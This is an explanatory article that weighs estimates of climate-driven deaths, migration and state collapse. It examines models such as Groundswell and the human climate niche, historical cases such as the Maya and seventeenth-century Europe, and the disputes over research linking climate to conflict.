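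In a newer study of 854 European cities, Pierre Masselot and colleagues (2025) project about 2.3 million additional deaths from heat and cold by 2099 if emissions are high and there is little adaptation. This figure already subtracts the deaths that milder winters would prevent.

Estimates of deaths now and in the coming decades are much lower than those for the end of the century. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, up 63% since the 1990s. Spratt notes that warming did not cause all of these deaths. According to climatetippingpoints.info, climate change will contribute to about 250,000 deaths a year in the coming decades. That figure comes from a World Health Organization assessment in which child undernutrition accounts for the most deaths, about 95,000 a year.

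### The rule of one death per thousand tonnes

The closest published estimate to billions of deaths comes from Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt, who reviewed the literature and proposed that burning about 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one future premature death. By that rule, 2°C of warming would kill about a billion people over the next century, with a range of 300 million to 3 billion. Spratt scales the range in proportion to 3°C of warming, which gives 450 million to 4.5 billion deaths.

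Bressler's model gives a death rate close to the rule's, but only for a little extra carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. In the model, one person dies by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of that extra carbon dioxide, while the rule's thousand tonnes of carbon produces about 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Applying Bressler's rate to 80 years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year gives about 720 million deaths, nearly nine times the 83 million that the model itself produces. The larger figure is too high because later emissions have less time to do harm before 2100 and because, in the model, each additional degree kills more people than the one before. The rule does count deaths after 2100, which Bressler leaves out, but it is better read as a rough order of magnitude than as the result of a model.

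### How the totals compare

| Source | Deaths | Warming and period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler | 83 million | 4.1°C, 2020–2100 | Model of deaths from temperature |
| Kerr | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions | Worst case for food, this century | Expert judgement on famine |
| Pearce and Parncutt | 1 billion (300 million–3 billion) | 2°C, over about a century | Rule of thumb from a review |
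| Hallam | 6 billion | By 2100 | No published model |

Hallam's figure is about 70 times Bressler's. Spread over 80 years, it would mean 75 million extra deaths a year, more than doubling the current number from all causes. The mortality models project far fewer deaths, even with warming well above what current policies are likely to cause by 2100.

But the models cover only part of the danger. Bressler's total leaves out infectious disease, floods, failures of the food supply and war. Carleton and colleagues used deaths from all causes, so their curves capture some indirect effects of hot years, such as hunger after a poor local harvest. The curves cannot capture events absent from the records, such as a week of lethal humid heat during a power cut in a very large city, or several years of failed harvests around the world.

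Famine is the most important omission, and past deaths from hunger are a poor guide to how many people future famines could kill. China's famine of 1959–1961 killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people, largely because the government kept taking grain from starving villages. A crop model that simulated the harvests perfectly could still have missed most of those deaths.

Food models can project billions of deaths if the shock is large enough. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues simulated a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and most of the world's food production fails. They estimated that more than five billion people could starve within about two years. No projection of warming this century shows harvests falling nearly as much, so a death toll on that scale would probably require a war or some other breakdown that crop and heat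 models do not simulate.

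## How many people do migration models expect to move?

The most widely used global model of climate migration projects that 44 to 216 million people will move within their own countries by 2050 because of climate change. The upper figure is almost 3% of the projected population of the regions in the model. Claims that a billion or more people will lose their homes mostly come from counting everyone who lives in a threatened place, without modelling who would leave.

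A low migration figure isn't necessarily good news, because moving costs money and there is evidence that a worsening climate leaves some of the poorest people unable to leave.

### Norman Myers and the 200 million

In 1993 Norman Myers, an environmental scientist at Oxford, predicted 150 million "environmental refugees" by 2050. *Unpacking Sanders' 'Climate Refugee' Statistic* (2019), a FactCheck.org review, traces how the figure grew. Myers estimated how many people rising seas might affect in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Egypt and China, then added 50 million for food shortages. He raised the total to 200 million in 1995, and in 2007 he told the charity Christian Aid that he expected about 250 million.

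Migration researchers object that Myers counted people at risk as people who would move. Stephen Castles, a migration scholar who knew Myers, told BBC Radio 4's *More or Less* (2013) that Myers worked out which areas the sea would flood if it rose by, say, 50 centimetres, and assumed that everyone living there would have to migrate. But *A review of estimating population exposure to sea-level rise* describes moving as one of three ways to adapt to higher seas, along with holding back the water and finding ways to live with it.

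The forecast of 50 million by 2010 came from an earlier estimate. According to Myers, in *Environmental Refugees*, a 2005 conference paper, there were at least 25 million environmental refugees in 1995, and the number could well double by 2010. The 25 million appears to be a sum of rough regional figures:

- 5 million in the Sahel
- 4 million in the Horn of Africa
- 7 million in the rest of sub-Saharan Africa
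- 6 million in China
- 2 million in Mexico
- 1 million people whom dams and other public works had displaced

Many of these people had moved for reasons other than climate change. Myers wrote that the Chinese migrants had abandoned their farms because decades of population growth had left too little land.

*Ranks Of 'Environmental Refugees' Swell* (2005) reports that the United Nations University repeated the forecast of 50 million environmental refugees in October 2005. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the forecast on a map. *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees* (Bojanowski, 2011) reports that the expected migration had not appeared by 2011 and that populations were growing in the places the forecast had identified as danger zones. UNEP took the map down, and a spokesman told the BBC that it was wrong. According to IISD's summary, Achim Steiner, then head of UNEP, gave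 a different reason, which was that some media reports had mistakenly presented the findings as the UN's own.

A researcher told Carbon Brief's *Missing migrants* that a growing population does not prove that nobody left. If a region has 200,000 more births than deaths in a year and 100,000 people leave, its population still grows. The forecast was therefore hard to confirm or refute, because nobody could say which migrants to count. Myers defended his approach by saying it was better to be "roughly right than precisely wrong".

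Other estimates often relied on Myers's. In 2007 Christian Aid warned that at least a billion people could be displaced by 2050, but most of that total came from human rights abuses and development projects. The environmental part was 300 million, of which 250 million came from Myers. A senior UN refugee official used a range of 200 to 250 million in 2008, and in 2019 US senator Bernie Sanders said the United Nations was predicting "hundreds of millions of climate refugees". The UN's migration agency, the International Organization for Migration, has mentioned published estimates from 25 million to 1 billion but has declined to endorse any.

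The word "refugee" is also misleading, because in international law a refugee has crossed a border to escape persecution or serious public disorder. Myers also counted people who stayed in their own country as refugees.

### The 1.2 billion in threatened countries

The best-known figure above a billion, 1.2 billion, comes from the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank that ranks countries by how peaceful they are. Its 2020 register of ecological threats covered 157 countries and territories. *Ecological displacements are not climate displacements*, published on the institute's Vision of Humanity website, explains the calculation. The institute identified countries with low "societal resilience" that faced either scarce resources or major natural disasters. About 740 million people lived in countries with scarce resources and about 1 billion in countries at risk of disasters. Subtracting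 the roughly 540 million people who were in both groups gives 1.2 billion.

The figure of 1.2 billion is the whole population of the 31 countries on the list, including people whose own district may never flood or run short of water. The threats also include population growth, and the institute says displacement due to climate change can be only a subset of the total.

The claim became stronger as it spread. The Institute for Economics & Peace's press release, *Over one billion people at threat of being displaced by 2050* (2020), attributed the threat to a combination of environmental change, conflict and civil unrest. On the same day, the charity Mercy Corps, a partner in the project, announced the findings under the headline *New Report Shows Climate Crisis to Displace One Billion People by 2050* (2020). This headline mentioned only the climate crisis and predicted that people would be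 displaced, rather than saying they were at threat of it.

Similar figures still make news. In October 2026, an *Irish Examiner* headline about an Oxfam report said that climate change could displace a tenth of the world's population by 2050 (Costa (2026), in *One in 10 of the world's population could be displaced*), which would be nearly a billion people.

### How the Groundswell model works

The World Bank's Groundswell project tried to estimate how many people would actually move. Kumari Rigaud, de Sherbinin and colleagues (2018), in *Groundswell*, describe the method, which has five steps:

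1. Divide each country into squares about 14 kilometres across and map where people lived in 2010.
2. Calculate how attractive each square is, based on how many people live in and near it and on local conditions.
3. Take the country's projected population growth for the next decade and share it among the squares in proportion to their attractiveness. The model does this separately for towns and countryside.
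4. Repeat for each decade until 2050, once with the effects of climate change and once without.
5. Compare the two maps, and add up the extra people in every square that has more of them with climate change than without. The model counts these people as climate migrants.

The attractiveness of square i is

vᵢ = Aᵢ × lᵢ × Σ Pⱼ^α × e^(−β × dᵢⱼ)

where Pⱼ is the population of square j, dᵢⱼ is its distance from square i, and the sum runs over the surrounding squares. The formula is called a gravity equation because large, nearby populations exert the strongest pull. The term lᵢ excludes land where people cannot settle, such as nature reserves or coasts that the sea will cover. Aᵢ adjusts for local conditions, including water supply and harvests.

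The researchers chose α and β to match how populations changed between 1990 and 2010. Some squares still grew faster or slower than the equation predicted, and the researchers estimated how much of that error was associated with unusually good or bad harvests and water supplies. They used this relationship to set Aᵢ for the future.

In an example with invented numbers, a country consists of a city with 800,000 people and a farming district with 400,000. The value of α is 1, and the distance between the two places halves what each adds to the other's attractiveness. Attractiveness, in thousands, is then 800 + 200 = 1,000 for the city and 400 + 400 = 800 for the district. The country's population grows by 144,000 in a decade. In the version with climate change, drought makes the district 25% less attractive.

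| | City | Farming district |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness without drought | 1,000 | 800 |
| Growth without drought | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| Attractiveness with drought | 1,000 | 600 |
| Growth with drought | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| Difference | +10,000 | −10,000 |

The model would count 10,000 climate migrants, although the farming district still gains 54,000 people. The 10,000 might include farmers who left and people who would have moved to the district under better conditions but went to the city instead.

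Kumari Rigaud and colleagues acknowledge that gravity models do not simulate migration directly. They assume that births and deaths follow similar patterns with and without the climate effects, so they attribute any difference between the maps to migration. Deaths could also look like migration in the historical data. If a drought killed many children in a district, its population would grow slowly, just as if families had left.

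### The range of 44 to 216 million

The first report covered three regions, and *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement, Kumari Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) added three more. The table shows the highest estimates for 2050.

| Region | Internal climate migrants (millions) | Share of the region's population |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 85.7 | 4.2% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 48.4 | 2.5% |
| South Asia | 40.5 | 1.8% |
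| North Africa | 19.3 | 9.0% |
| Latin America | 17.1 | 2.6% |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 5.1 | 2.3% |
| Total | 216 | Almost 3% |

The 216 million figure is the top of the range for a pessimistic scenario that combines unequal development with RCP8.5, an emissions path that scenario designers now consider implausible. The 44 million figure, about 0.6% of the population, is the bottom of the range for a scenario with the same development but low emissions. The World Bank uses this gap to say that early action could reduce migration by up to 80%. But the gap includes disagreement between the models as well as the effect of policy, because it runs from the top of one range to the bottom of another. The benefit of cutting emissions is therefore probably smaller than 80%.

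Clement and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low. The estimates leave out sudden disasters (except where repeated shocks reduce harvests or water over several years), anyone who crosses a border, the Middle East, small island states and most rich countries.

Other choices push the estimates up. For the high-emissions scenarios, the researchers treated land as uninhabitable by 2050 if a two-metre rise in the sea would put it under water. Only about 25 centimetres of that was the central projection for sea-level rise. The rest was an allowance for storm surges, which they applied to every coast. They admit that they chose round numbers partly for convenience, and because a smaller rise would barely have registered in 14-kilometre squares. But many people already live on land that a storm surge could flood, especially behind sea walls.

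Gravity equations also may not be able to predict change. In 2022 Robert Beyer, Jacob Schewe and Hermann Lotze-Campen tested them on migration between countries. The equations described well which pairs of countries exchange many migrants, but not how the flows rise and fall over time. Schewe also worked on both Groundswell reports. Groundswell uses a different kind of gravity equation and applies it within countries, so the criticism may not fully apply. But its model still has to predict change over time, and it is fitted to only two decades of data.

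Even 216 million internal migrants would not amount to a global collapse. China's censuses counted about 221 million people living away from their registered home area in 2010 and 376 million in 2020, an increase of 155 million in one country in ten years. Movement on this scale can therefore happen without bringing down a society, although most of these people moved for work in a growing economy, which is much easier to cope with than flight from failing farms.

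The model could not have shown a collapse, because it takes each country's total population from an existing projection, so climate change cannot raise the number of deaths in the model. The researchers also explicitly exclude wars and market crashes.

### The human climate niche

Much larger numbers come from research on the "human climate niche", the range of climates in which most people have lived. Chi Xu and colleagues published the first global estimate in 2020. They fitted a smooth curve relating population density to average annual temperature around the world, for the present and, using archaeological data, for 500 and 6,000 years ago. The curve kept much the same shape. Population density is highest at around 13°C, with a smaller peak in hotter places, mainly the monsoon regions of Asia.

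To project the future, researchers keep the curve fixed and change the climate. Suppose 1% of people have historically lived in very hot places, and warming and population growth raise this to 21%. The extra 20% are "outside the niche". The calculation gives the number of people who would have to move to restore the old pattern, without considering whether they would want to.

Xu and colleagues combined RCP8.5 with rapid population growth and projected that, if nobody moved, about a third of humanity would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. Only 0.8% of the world's land is that hot now. The researchers wrote that people will not simply follow the shifting climate, because people can adapt where they are and have many other reasons to stay or go.

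In 2023 Tim Lenton, Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with more moderate assumptions. With 2.7°C of warming and a population of 9.5 billion, about 2 billion people would live in places hotter than the 29°C threshold late this century, compared with about 400 million at 1.5°C. Kemp and colleagues also estimate 2 billion and assume similar warming, 2.8°C, but by around 2070 and with faster population growth. So the figure of 2 billion, unlike many alarming figures, does not require more warming than current policies are likely to cause.

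The niche estimate still counts people exposed, so deriving migration flows from it requires a theory of who leaves and where they go. *Climate change and human mobility will shape dengue emergence risk in Europe* (2026) does this by assuming that the change in a place's suitability measures its potential for migration. Because most people still migrate for economic reasons, the paper splits the pull on migrants between the nearest places with a better climate and the nearest cities. A single parameter sets the balance, so the flows depend on the value chosen for it as well as on the niche.

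The niche is also open to several objections:

- **Population density has many causes.** People settled where there were rivers, good soils, ports and, later, factories. A thinly populated climate may be unpopular for reasons other than heat.
- **An annual average is a poor measure of danger.** It ignores humidity and does not distinguish a steady climate from one with deadly summers. Singapore's average is about 28°C, just below the line, and it is one of the richest places in the world.
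- **Technology changes what people can tolerate.** Millions of migrants have moved to the hot cities of the Persian Gulf for work. But that took money and air conditioning, which many people in the Sahel and rural India don't have.

The economic study by Burke and colleagues offers the best reply to the first objection. Its method removes the effect of soils and ports, and it also found an optimum of about 13°C. This supports the idea that heat harms societies, but it does not show that people leave once the average temperature passes 29°C.

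### Why the poorest may stay

Studies of past migration suggest that bad weather increases migration slightly. In 2020 Roman Hoffmann and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared countries. When environmental conditions changed by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, migration rose by an average of about 0.02 standard deviations. Most of the movement was within countries or to other low- and middle-income countries. The link was strongest in studies of middle-income and agricultural countries.

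In a 2016 study, Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri examined 115 countries between 1960 and 2000. They found that rising temperatures led more people in middle-income countries to move to cities or abroad, but fewer people in the poorest countries to do so.

Drought gives farming families a reason to move but also leaves them with less money to do it. Suppose moving to the city costs $500 and a drought costs every farming family $200. A family with savings of $2,000 now has a stronger reason to go and can still afford it. A family with $600 could have gone before the drought but is now $100 short. Researchers call people in this position "trapped populations".

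*Migration crisis*, an article on the website Earth.com, reports a 2022 projection by Hélène Benveniste and colleagues that emigration by low-income people will be about 10% lower in 2100 than it would be without climate change, and as much as 35% lower in their most pessimistic scenarios. The article gives the example of Nepal, where many farming families get through bad harvests by sending one member to work abroad. A severe enough drought destroys the harvest and leaves them unable to afford the fare.

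This evidence seems to conflict with Groundswell, which projects the most climate migrants in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region. Its gravity equation does not account for whether people can pay for the journey. Moves within a country are usually cheaper than moves abroad, so both findings could be right, but Cattaneo and Peri found that heat also reduced rural people's migration to cities within poor countries.

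Migration is an unreliable measure of how badly a society is doing. If a drought ruins a million people and none of them can leave, the number of migrants does not rise. People who do leave may be better off for it, and the money they send home can help others stay. In *Broadening climate migration research across impacts, adaptation and mitigation*, Cattaneo, Shayegh and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have concentrated on whether climate causes migration and often overlook how migration changes the damage from climate change.

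### Projections of migration between countries

Recent projections give little support to the idea that climate change will drive huge numbers of people across borders. Benveniste and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 125,000 moves from 168 countries to 23 destinations, and over 480,000 moves within 71 countries. They sorted migrants into 32 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then compared their moves with daily records of temperature and soil moisture.

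According to Stanford University's *Study finds extreme weather changes who migrates, not just how many*, accounting for differences in how the groups responded made predictions of cross-border migration up to 12 times better. But even in the improved model, weather explains no more than 1% of past changes in international migration.

The study projects that, with warming close to what current policies imply, migration rates late this century will change by between −31% and +26%, depending on the group. An average over all groups would hide most of this variation. According to Tired Earth (2025), an environmental website, older people with little education would move more, while younger people with little education would move less.

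Weather may have explained little of past migration because wages, wars and border rules varied much more. If the climate moves far outside its historical range, weather's share could rise above 1%, but a statistical model of past migration cannot show by how much.

Economic models instead calculate where people would be better off and what moving there would cost them. In 2022 Michał Burzyński and colleagues estimated that climate change would cause about 62 million working-age people to move permanently this century, many of them within their own countries. They thought massive migration between countries was unlikely unless very pessimistic climate scenarios coincided with much more open borders.

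Burzynski (2026), in *Projecting Climate-Induced Migration*, extends this kind of model to 2090. He concludes, in what he calls a pessimistic finding, that migration is not a plausible way for people to escape the effects of climate change under today's strict barriers, and that being unable to move pushes millions into extreme poverty. If the barriers fell, more people would move and fewer would be trapped.

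### Disaster displacement and lasting migration

Counts of people who flee disasters are often much higher than these projections, but they include many people who go home within weeks, as millions did after the 2022 floods in Pakistan. *Migration and sustainable development* reports that weather disasters have displaced more than 25 million people a year within their own countries over the past decade. Floods and storms are the main causes.

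The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which compiles the best-known displacement figures, counts each movement, including evacuations before a storm arrives, so someone who flees twice in a year is counted twice. It recorded 45.8 million displacements by disasters in 2024, but only 9.8 million people were still displaced by disasters at the end of that year. If those figures were typical, the average displacement would last about 11 weeks, though some people return after a night in a shelter and others are still away years later.

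Politicians have confused the two kinds of figure. In 2013 Chris Bryant, a British politician, said that climate change had displaced 20 million people in 2008. Alex Randall, who worked for a charity that campaigns on climate migration, told BBC Radio 4 that the number covered everyone who had fled a natural disaster of any kind. Climate change may make some disasters more likely, but it did not cause all of those in 2008.

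Adding up the annual counts makes the error much larger. At the 2024 rate, disasters would cause more than 1.1 billion displacements in 25 years. Reporting that total as a billion climate migrants by 2050 would mean including people who fled earthquakes, counting many people several times, and treating those who had gone home as if they had left for good.

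## How could climate shocks lead to state failure, and can that be modelled?

A drought or a run of failed harvests is most dangerous to a state that is already weak. Food prices rise and tax revenue falls just when people need more help, and armed groups find it easier to recruit. Researchers have evidence for several of these steps from history and modern wars. But nobody has combined them into a model that gives a credible probability of state failure, and a wider collapse is even harder to model.

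A large rebellion in the Ottoman Empire in the 1590s shows how much can depend on a government's decisions. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a review of historical and modern research, describes the historian Sam White's explanation that the government set off the revolt by requisitioning army supplies from a region already suffering exceptional drought, cold and famine. In accounts like White's, the weather is necessary to explain the rebellion but could not have caused it alone.

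### Europe's seventeenth-century crisis

In *The causality analysis of climate change and large-scale human crisis* (2011), Zhang, Lee and colleagues tried to trace every step from cold weather to a falling population. They collected 16 sets of data on climate and society in Europe from 1500 to 1800, including grain yields, wages, body height, wars and plagues. The coldest phase, from 1560 to 1660, overlaps with what historians call the General Crisis of the Seventeenth Century.

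When the climate cooled, growing seasons shortened and harvests suffered at once. The population was still growing by about 0.4% a year, so grain became more expensive and real wages fell. Unrest, war, famine and epidemics came 5 to 30 years after food per person fell. There were 41% more wars in the cold phase, and Europeans became about 2 centimetres shorter in the late sixteenth century. During the worst wars and famines, between 1620 and 1650, the population shrank by 0.3% a year.

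To check the order of events, Zhang and colleagues used a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series helps to predict another:

yₜ = a + Σ bᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + Σ cᵢ xₜ₋ᵢ + error

Here y might be the number of wars and x the price of grain. The b terms measure how well past wars predict present ones. If the c terms are not all zero, past grain prices improve the prediction, and statisticians say x "Granger-causes" y. All 17 links in the proposed chain passed this test. Passing shows that one change tends to come before another, but a third factor could still cause both.

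Zhang and colleagues reported that all 120 pairs of variables were significantly correlated, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they had first smoothed the data with a 40-year filter. Smoothing makes neighbouring years almost identical, so 300 years of data contain only about as much information as 15 independent observations. With 15 independent observations, a correlation has to be about 0.51 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.11 for 300.

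Zhang and colleagues also used grain prices to identify periods of crisis. They obtained 1264–1359 and 1559–1652, close to historians' dates. But they set the threshold for a crisis at the grain price in 1560, when the later crisis began, so its start was bound to match. The medieval crisis is a fairer test, but it is only one case.

Other researchers have challenged the link between climate and war. A review led by the environmental historian Degroot (2022) cites newer statistical work that allows for gaps and errors in the historical records of war. This work suggests that some of the correlations reported for Europe did not exist.

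Pei, Zhang and colleagues later separated slow changes from short-term ones in *Climate Change and Macro-Economic Cycles in Pre-Industrial Europe* (2014), and found that climate had a significant effect on the economy only over the long term. If so, Europe's crisis is a better guide to the effects of decades of pressure on food supplies than to the effects of a single bad year.

### The Classic Maya

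The best-known case of climate-driven collapse is the Classic Maya, whose lowland cities on the Yucatán Peninsula declined in the ninth and tenth centuries. In the 1990s researchers studying sediment from Lake Chichancanab found signs of severe droughts during those centuries. Nicholas Evans and colleagues estimated in 2018 that annual rainfall there had fallen by about half. Some researchers concluded that drought had forced people to abandon the cities.

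Degroot's review describes several objections that archaeologists raised. People abandoned the cities in the driest areas last, the opposite of what a simple drought theory predicts. There is also little evidence of mass starvation, which suggests that many people moved away and resettled. Maya culture survived, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

Later studies confirmed that the droughts were severe, and most archaeologists now treat them as one cause among several. People had also cleared much of the forest, cities were fighting one another, and trade routes had moved elsewhere. Earlier success in coping with a dry climate may have made people more vulnerable. They had built reservoirs and canals and grown maize in ways that saved water, but these measures were not enough when longer droughts coincided with war and political trouble.

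As the climate cooled, the Norse settlers in Greenland came to rely on communal seal hunts. This worked well until storms became more frequent and made the hunts dangerous. Adaptation can therefore postpone a crisis while making a society more dependent on one way of life.

The Maya case supports claims about political collapse much better than claims about mass death. Royal courts and large cities disappeared, but many people seem to have survived by leaving, so the case is a poor precedent for predictions of billions of deaths.

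### How researchers choose their cases

Historians and archaeologists have mostly studied societies that failed. Degroot led a 2021 article in *Nature* that criticised this habit. He told UPI that stories of failure had encouraged a belief that "historical societies inevitably crumbled when confronted with shifts in temperature or precipitation" (*Researchers offer nuanced method of studying climate society interactions*). Ljungqvist, Seim and Huhtamaa (2021) also found that climate historians had concentrated on extremely cold periods and on crises.

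Suppose severe drought hits 100 societies and spares another 100, and that ten of the first group collapse and five of the second. Drought has doubled the risk of collapse, from 5% to 10%, but 90% of the societies it hit survived. A researcher who studies only the 15 collapses finds drought in two thirds of them and might wrongly conclude that drought is usually fatal. Measuring the risk requires counting the societies that survived as well.

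Degroot and his co-authors looked for societies that survived changes in climate. In one case, winters in the eastern Mediterranean under Roman rule became wetter from the fifth century onwards, and this continued through a cold period called the Late Antique Little Ice Age. According to the Max Planck Society's *Learning from past climate changes*, farming thrived and many settlements grew. Trade spread the benefits, and rich landowners paid for dams that helped farmers manage the water.

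Extra rain in a dry region is an opportunity as well as a strain, so this case shows that a change of climate need not be harmful, but not that a society could withstand a severe drought. The Dutch Republic is a harder test, because it prospered during some of the coldest decades of the Little Ice Age. Varied diets, strong traditions of charity and ships that brought grain from elsewhere helped it do so.

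Surviving records also overrepresent empires, which leave archives and monuments, because small, mobile communities leave little behind. The Thule Inuit lived through the same cooling in Greenland as the Norse and stayed, but archaeologists have studied them far less. Degroot's review suggests that the field may have a "statist bias", which leads researchers to treat the end of a state as the end of its people.

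Researchers can avoid choosing cases by their outcome by comparing many societies under similar stress. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, describe a database of past crises that they are building for this purpose. They find that similar shocks led to outcomes ranging from resilience to complete collapse, depending on each society's culture, politics and economy.

### What history can tell industrial societies

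Zhang and colleagues think their findings apply to modern societies, where anything that seriously depletes resources, including climate change, could cause another general crisis. But their results suggest that industrial societies are better protected. When Europe cooled slightly again in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, prices, unrest, war and migration increased, but the population did not collapse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to emigration to other continents, trade and industrialisation.

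Another difference is that cold was the main threat to harvests in early modern Europe, whereas the danger now comes from heat. The relationship between temperature and harvests in 1600 therefore cannot be extended to 2100. The later steps, from expensive food to unrest and war, are more likely to still apply because they do not depend on why the harvest failed.

History might also make people too confident. According to Degroot's review, the temperature changes that accompanied past crises were far smaller than the warming that has already happened. Modern trade protects a country from a local harvest failure but exposes it to trouble elsewhere. Kemp and colleagues warn that large networks have their own weaknesses, particularly when a few dominant hubs connect everyone else. They advise care in drawing lessons from premodern societies and recommend studying how the effects of a climate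 shock vary with population density, inequality and type of government.

Past collapses are therefore good evidence that climate can contribute to the fall of a state, but we cannot reliably use them to estimate how likely that is in a country with railways, central banks and food aid.

### Climate and modern conflict

Researchers who study recent wars have far better data. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, combined 60 studies on everything from assault to civil war. They required each study to follow the same populations over time, using some version of this equation:

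conflictᵢₜ = β × climateᵢₜ + μᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ

The subscript i stands for a place and t for a period. μ captures permanent differences between places, such as history and geography, and θ captures changes over time that affect all places. β is the effect of unusual weather, and ε is a random error. Like the economic studies of past temperatures, the method compares each place with itself over time.

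Hsiang and colleagues measured climate in standard deviations of each place's normal weather. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, their median estimates were a 4% rise in violence between individuals and a 14% rise in conflict between groups. They expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050.

If the effect stays proportional, four standard deviations would mean 56% more conflict between groups. The table shows how the risk of civil war would change in two imaginary countries if it rose by the same percentage.

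| Country | Yearly risk now | Risk over 25 years | Yearly risk with 56% more conflict | Risk over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 2% | 40% | 3.1% | 55% |
| Stable | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.16% | 3.8% |

The same percentage increase adds 15 percentage points to the fragile country's risk but only about one to the stable country's. So even a large effect of climate on conflict would do most of its damage where war is already likely, and would not by itself bring down stable states.

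Like the economic studies, the table assumes that a hot year has the same effect as permanent warming, which may not be true. A 14% increase in conflict also may not lead to state failure, because the figure measures how often conflict occurs, and the additional conflicts could be riots and small clashes that would not bring down a government.

### Disputes over the conflict estimates

Economists and political scientists had already disagreed about whether warming increases civil war in Africa. In 2009 Marshall Burke and colleagues projected that warming would increase civil war in sub-Saharan Africa by about 54% by 2030, causing an extra 393,000 battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones. Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist, replied in 2010 that the link disappeared with a larger data set and different models. In *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict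 Links*, O'Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014) discuss this exchange and a later re-examination of the data by Hsiang and Kyle Meng, and attribute much of the disagreement to researchers' choices of data and models.

One such choice is whether to control for income. Poor countries have more civil wars, so political scientists often hold income constant to isolate the effect of the weather. Hsiang and colleagues consider this a mistake, because hot weather also makes countries poorer. If heat causes war only by reducing incomes, a model that holds income constant will find no effect of heat.

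In *One effect to rule them all* (2014), Buhaug and many co-authors objected to how the 60-study review had selected and combined the studies, and concluded that research on climate and conflict had produced "mixed and inconclusive results".

The critics argued in part that the studies were not independent. Of the 22 on climate and modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and many covered the same wars. In one case, the critics estimated a correlation of 0.6 between studies. If every pair of the 22 were correlated that strongly, the true margin of error would be about 3.7 times as wide as if the studies were independent (√(1 + 21 × 0.6) ≈ 3.7). Most pairs may be less strongly correlated, but the review's average was probably less precise than it appeared.

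Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that the critics had misclassified studies and made statistical errors. They said that correcting both gave much the same result as before, even with the critics' own rules for selecting studies. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) conceded a minor coding error but maintained that the concerns about the method were still valid.

Selection bias is a problem in modern as well as historical research. In 2018 Courtland Adams and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on places already in conflict and on places convenient to study. This makes it harder to learn why other hot, dry countries stay peaceful.

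The two camps eventually produced a joint estimate, published in *Nature* in 2019. Katharine Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts on climate and conflict, including Burke, Buhaug and John O'Loughlin. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3 and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They judged that low economic development, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence were much more important causes.

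The experts thought climate had been a minor cause of war so far, but expected it to matter more in future. On average, they saw a 13% chance that about 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance at about 4°C. A 26% chance that the risk of conflict will rise substantially is very different from a 26% chance that states will fail. The estimates are useful mainly because the group included people who had disagreed in print for years.

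### Forecasting state failure

Political scientists forecast state failure, but their best-known model accounts for climate only indirectly. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model that could distinguish countries heading for serious political instability from stable ones two years in advance, with over 80% accuracy. It used only four kinds of information: regime type, infant mortality, whether neighbouring countries were at war, and whether the state discriminated against minorities. A drought could change the forecast by, for example, raising infant mortality or contributing to a war in a neighbouring country.

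State failure is rare, so even a model with 80% accuracy raises many false alarms. Suppose that 3 of the world's roughly 160 larger countries are about to enter a crisis. A model that correctly classifies 80% of these countries and 80% of the stable ones would identify two or three of the coming crises, but would also raise false alarms for about 31 stable countries. The warnings could help an aid agency decide where to look more closely, but most would be wrong if treated as predictions of collapse.

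The model also forecasts only two years ahead. To forecast state failure in 2060, a researcher would need to know what kinds of government countries will have by then and which of their neighbours will be at war, and climate models cannot predict either.

### A causal map of collapse

Some researchers have mapped how climate change could cause a collapse, rather than forecasting one. In 2021 Catherine Richards and colleagues published a map of how this could happen through climate change's effects on food. They searched a database of academic publications and reviewed about 3,000 of them. They included only peer-reviewed articles in English that used data from 1990 or later and dealt mainly with climate change, food insecurity and one of three outcomes.

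No modern society has collapsed in the sense that earlier ones did, so Richards and colleagues used starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration as substitutes for collapse. They ended up with 41 sources: 9 on starvation, 20 on conflict deaths and 12 on emigration.

They then drew a causal loop diagram for each source. A plus sign on an arrow means the two things it connects change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. For example, a hotter climate reduces the harvest (minus), a smaller harvest raises prices (minus), and higher prices increase food insecurity (plus). The 41 diagrams contained about 950 variables and 1,150 links. The researchers grouped similar variables to reduce these to a single diagram with 39 variables, 105 links and about 32,000 feedback loops.

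The thickness of each arrow shows how many of the sources examined that link, and its colour shows which methods they used. Researchers have studied the link from food insecurity to conflict mostly with statistics. They have relied more on interviews and surveys to study the links from food insecurity to starvation and migration. The arrows towards the edge of the diagram are thin, partly because the search was not designed to find studies of those links.

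An arrow's thickness reflects the number of studies supporting a link rather than the strength of the effect, so twenty studies of a weak link would produce a thicker arrow than two studies of a strong one. When sources disagreed about the direction of a relationship, Richards and colleagues adopted the version with the most support. The final diagram therefore does not show some disagreements, or differences between countries.

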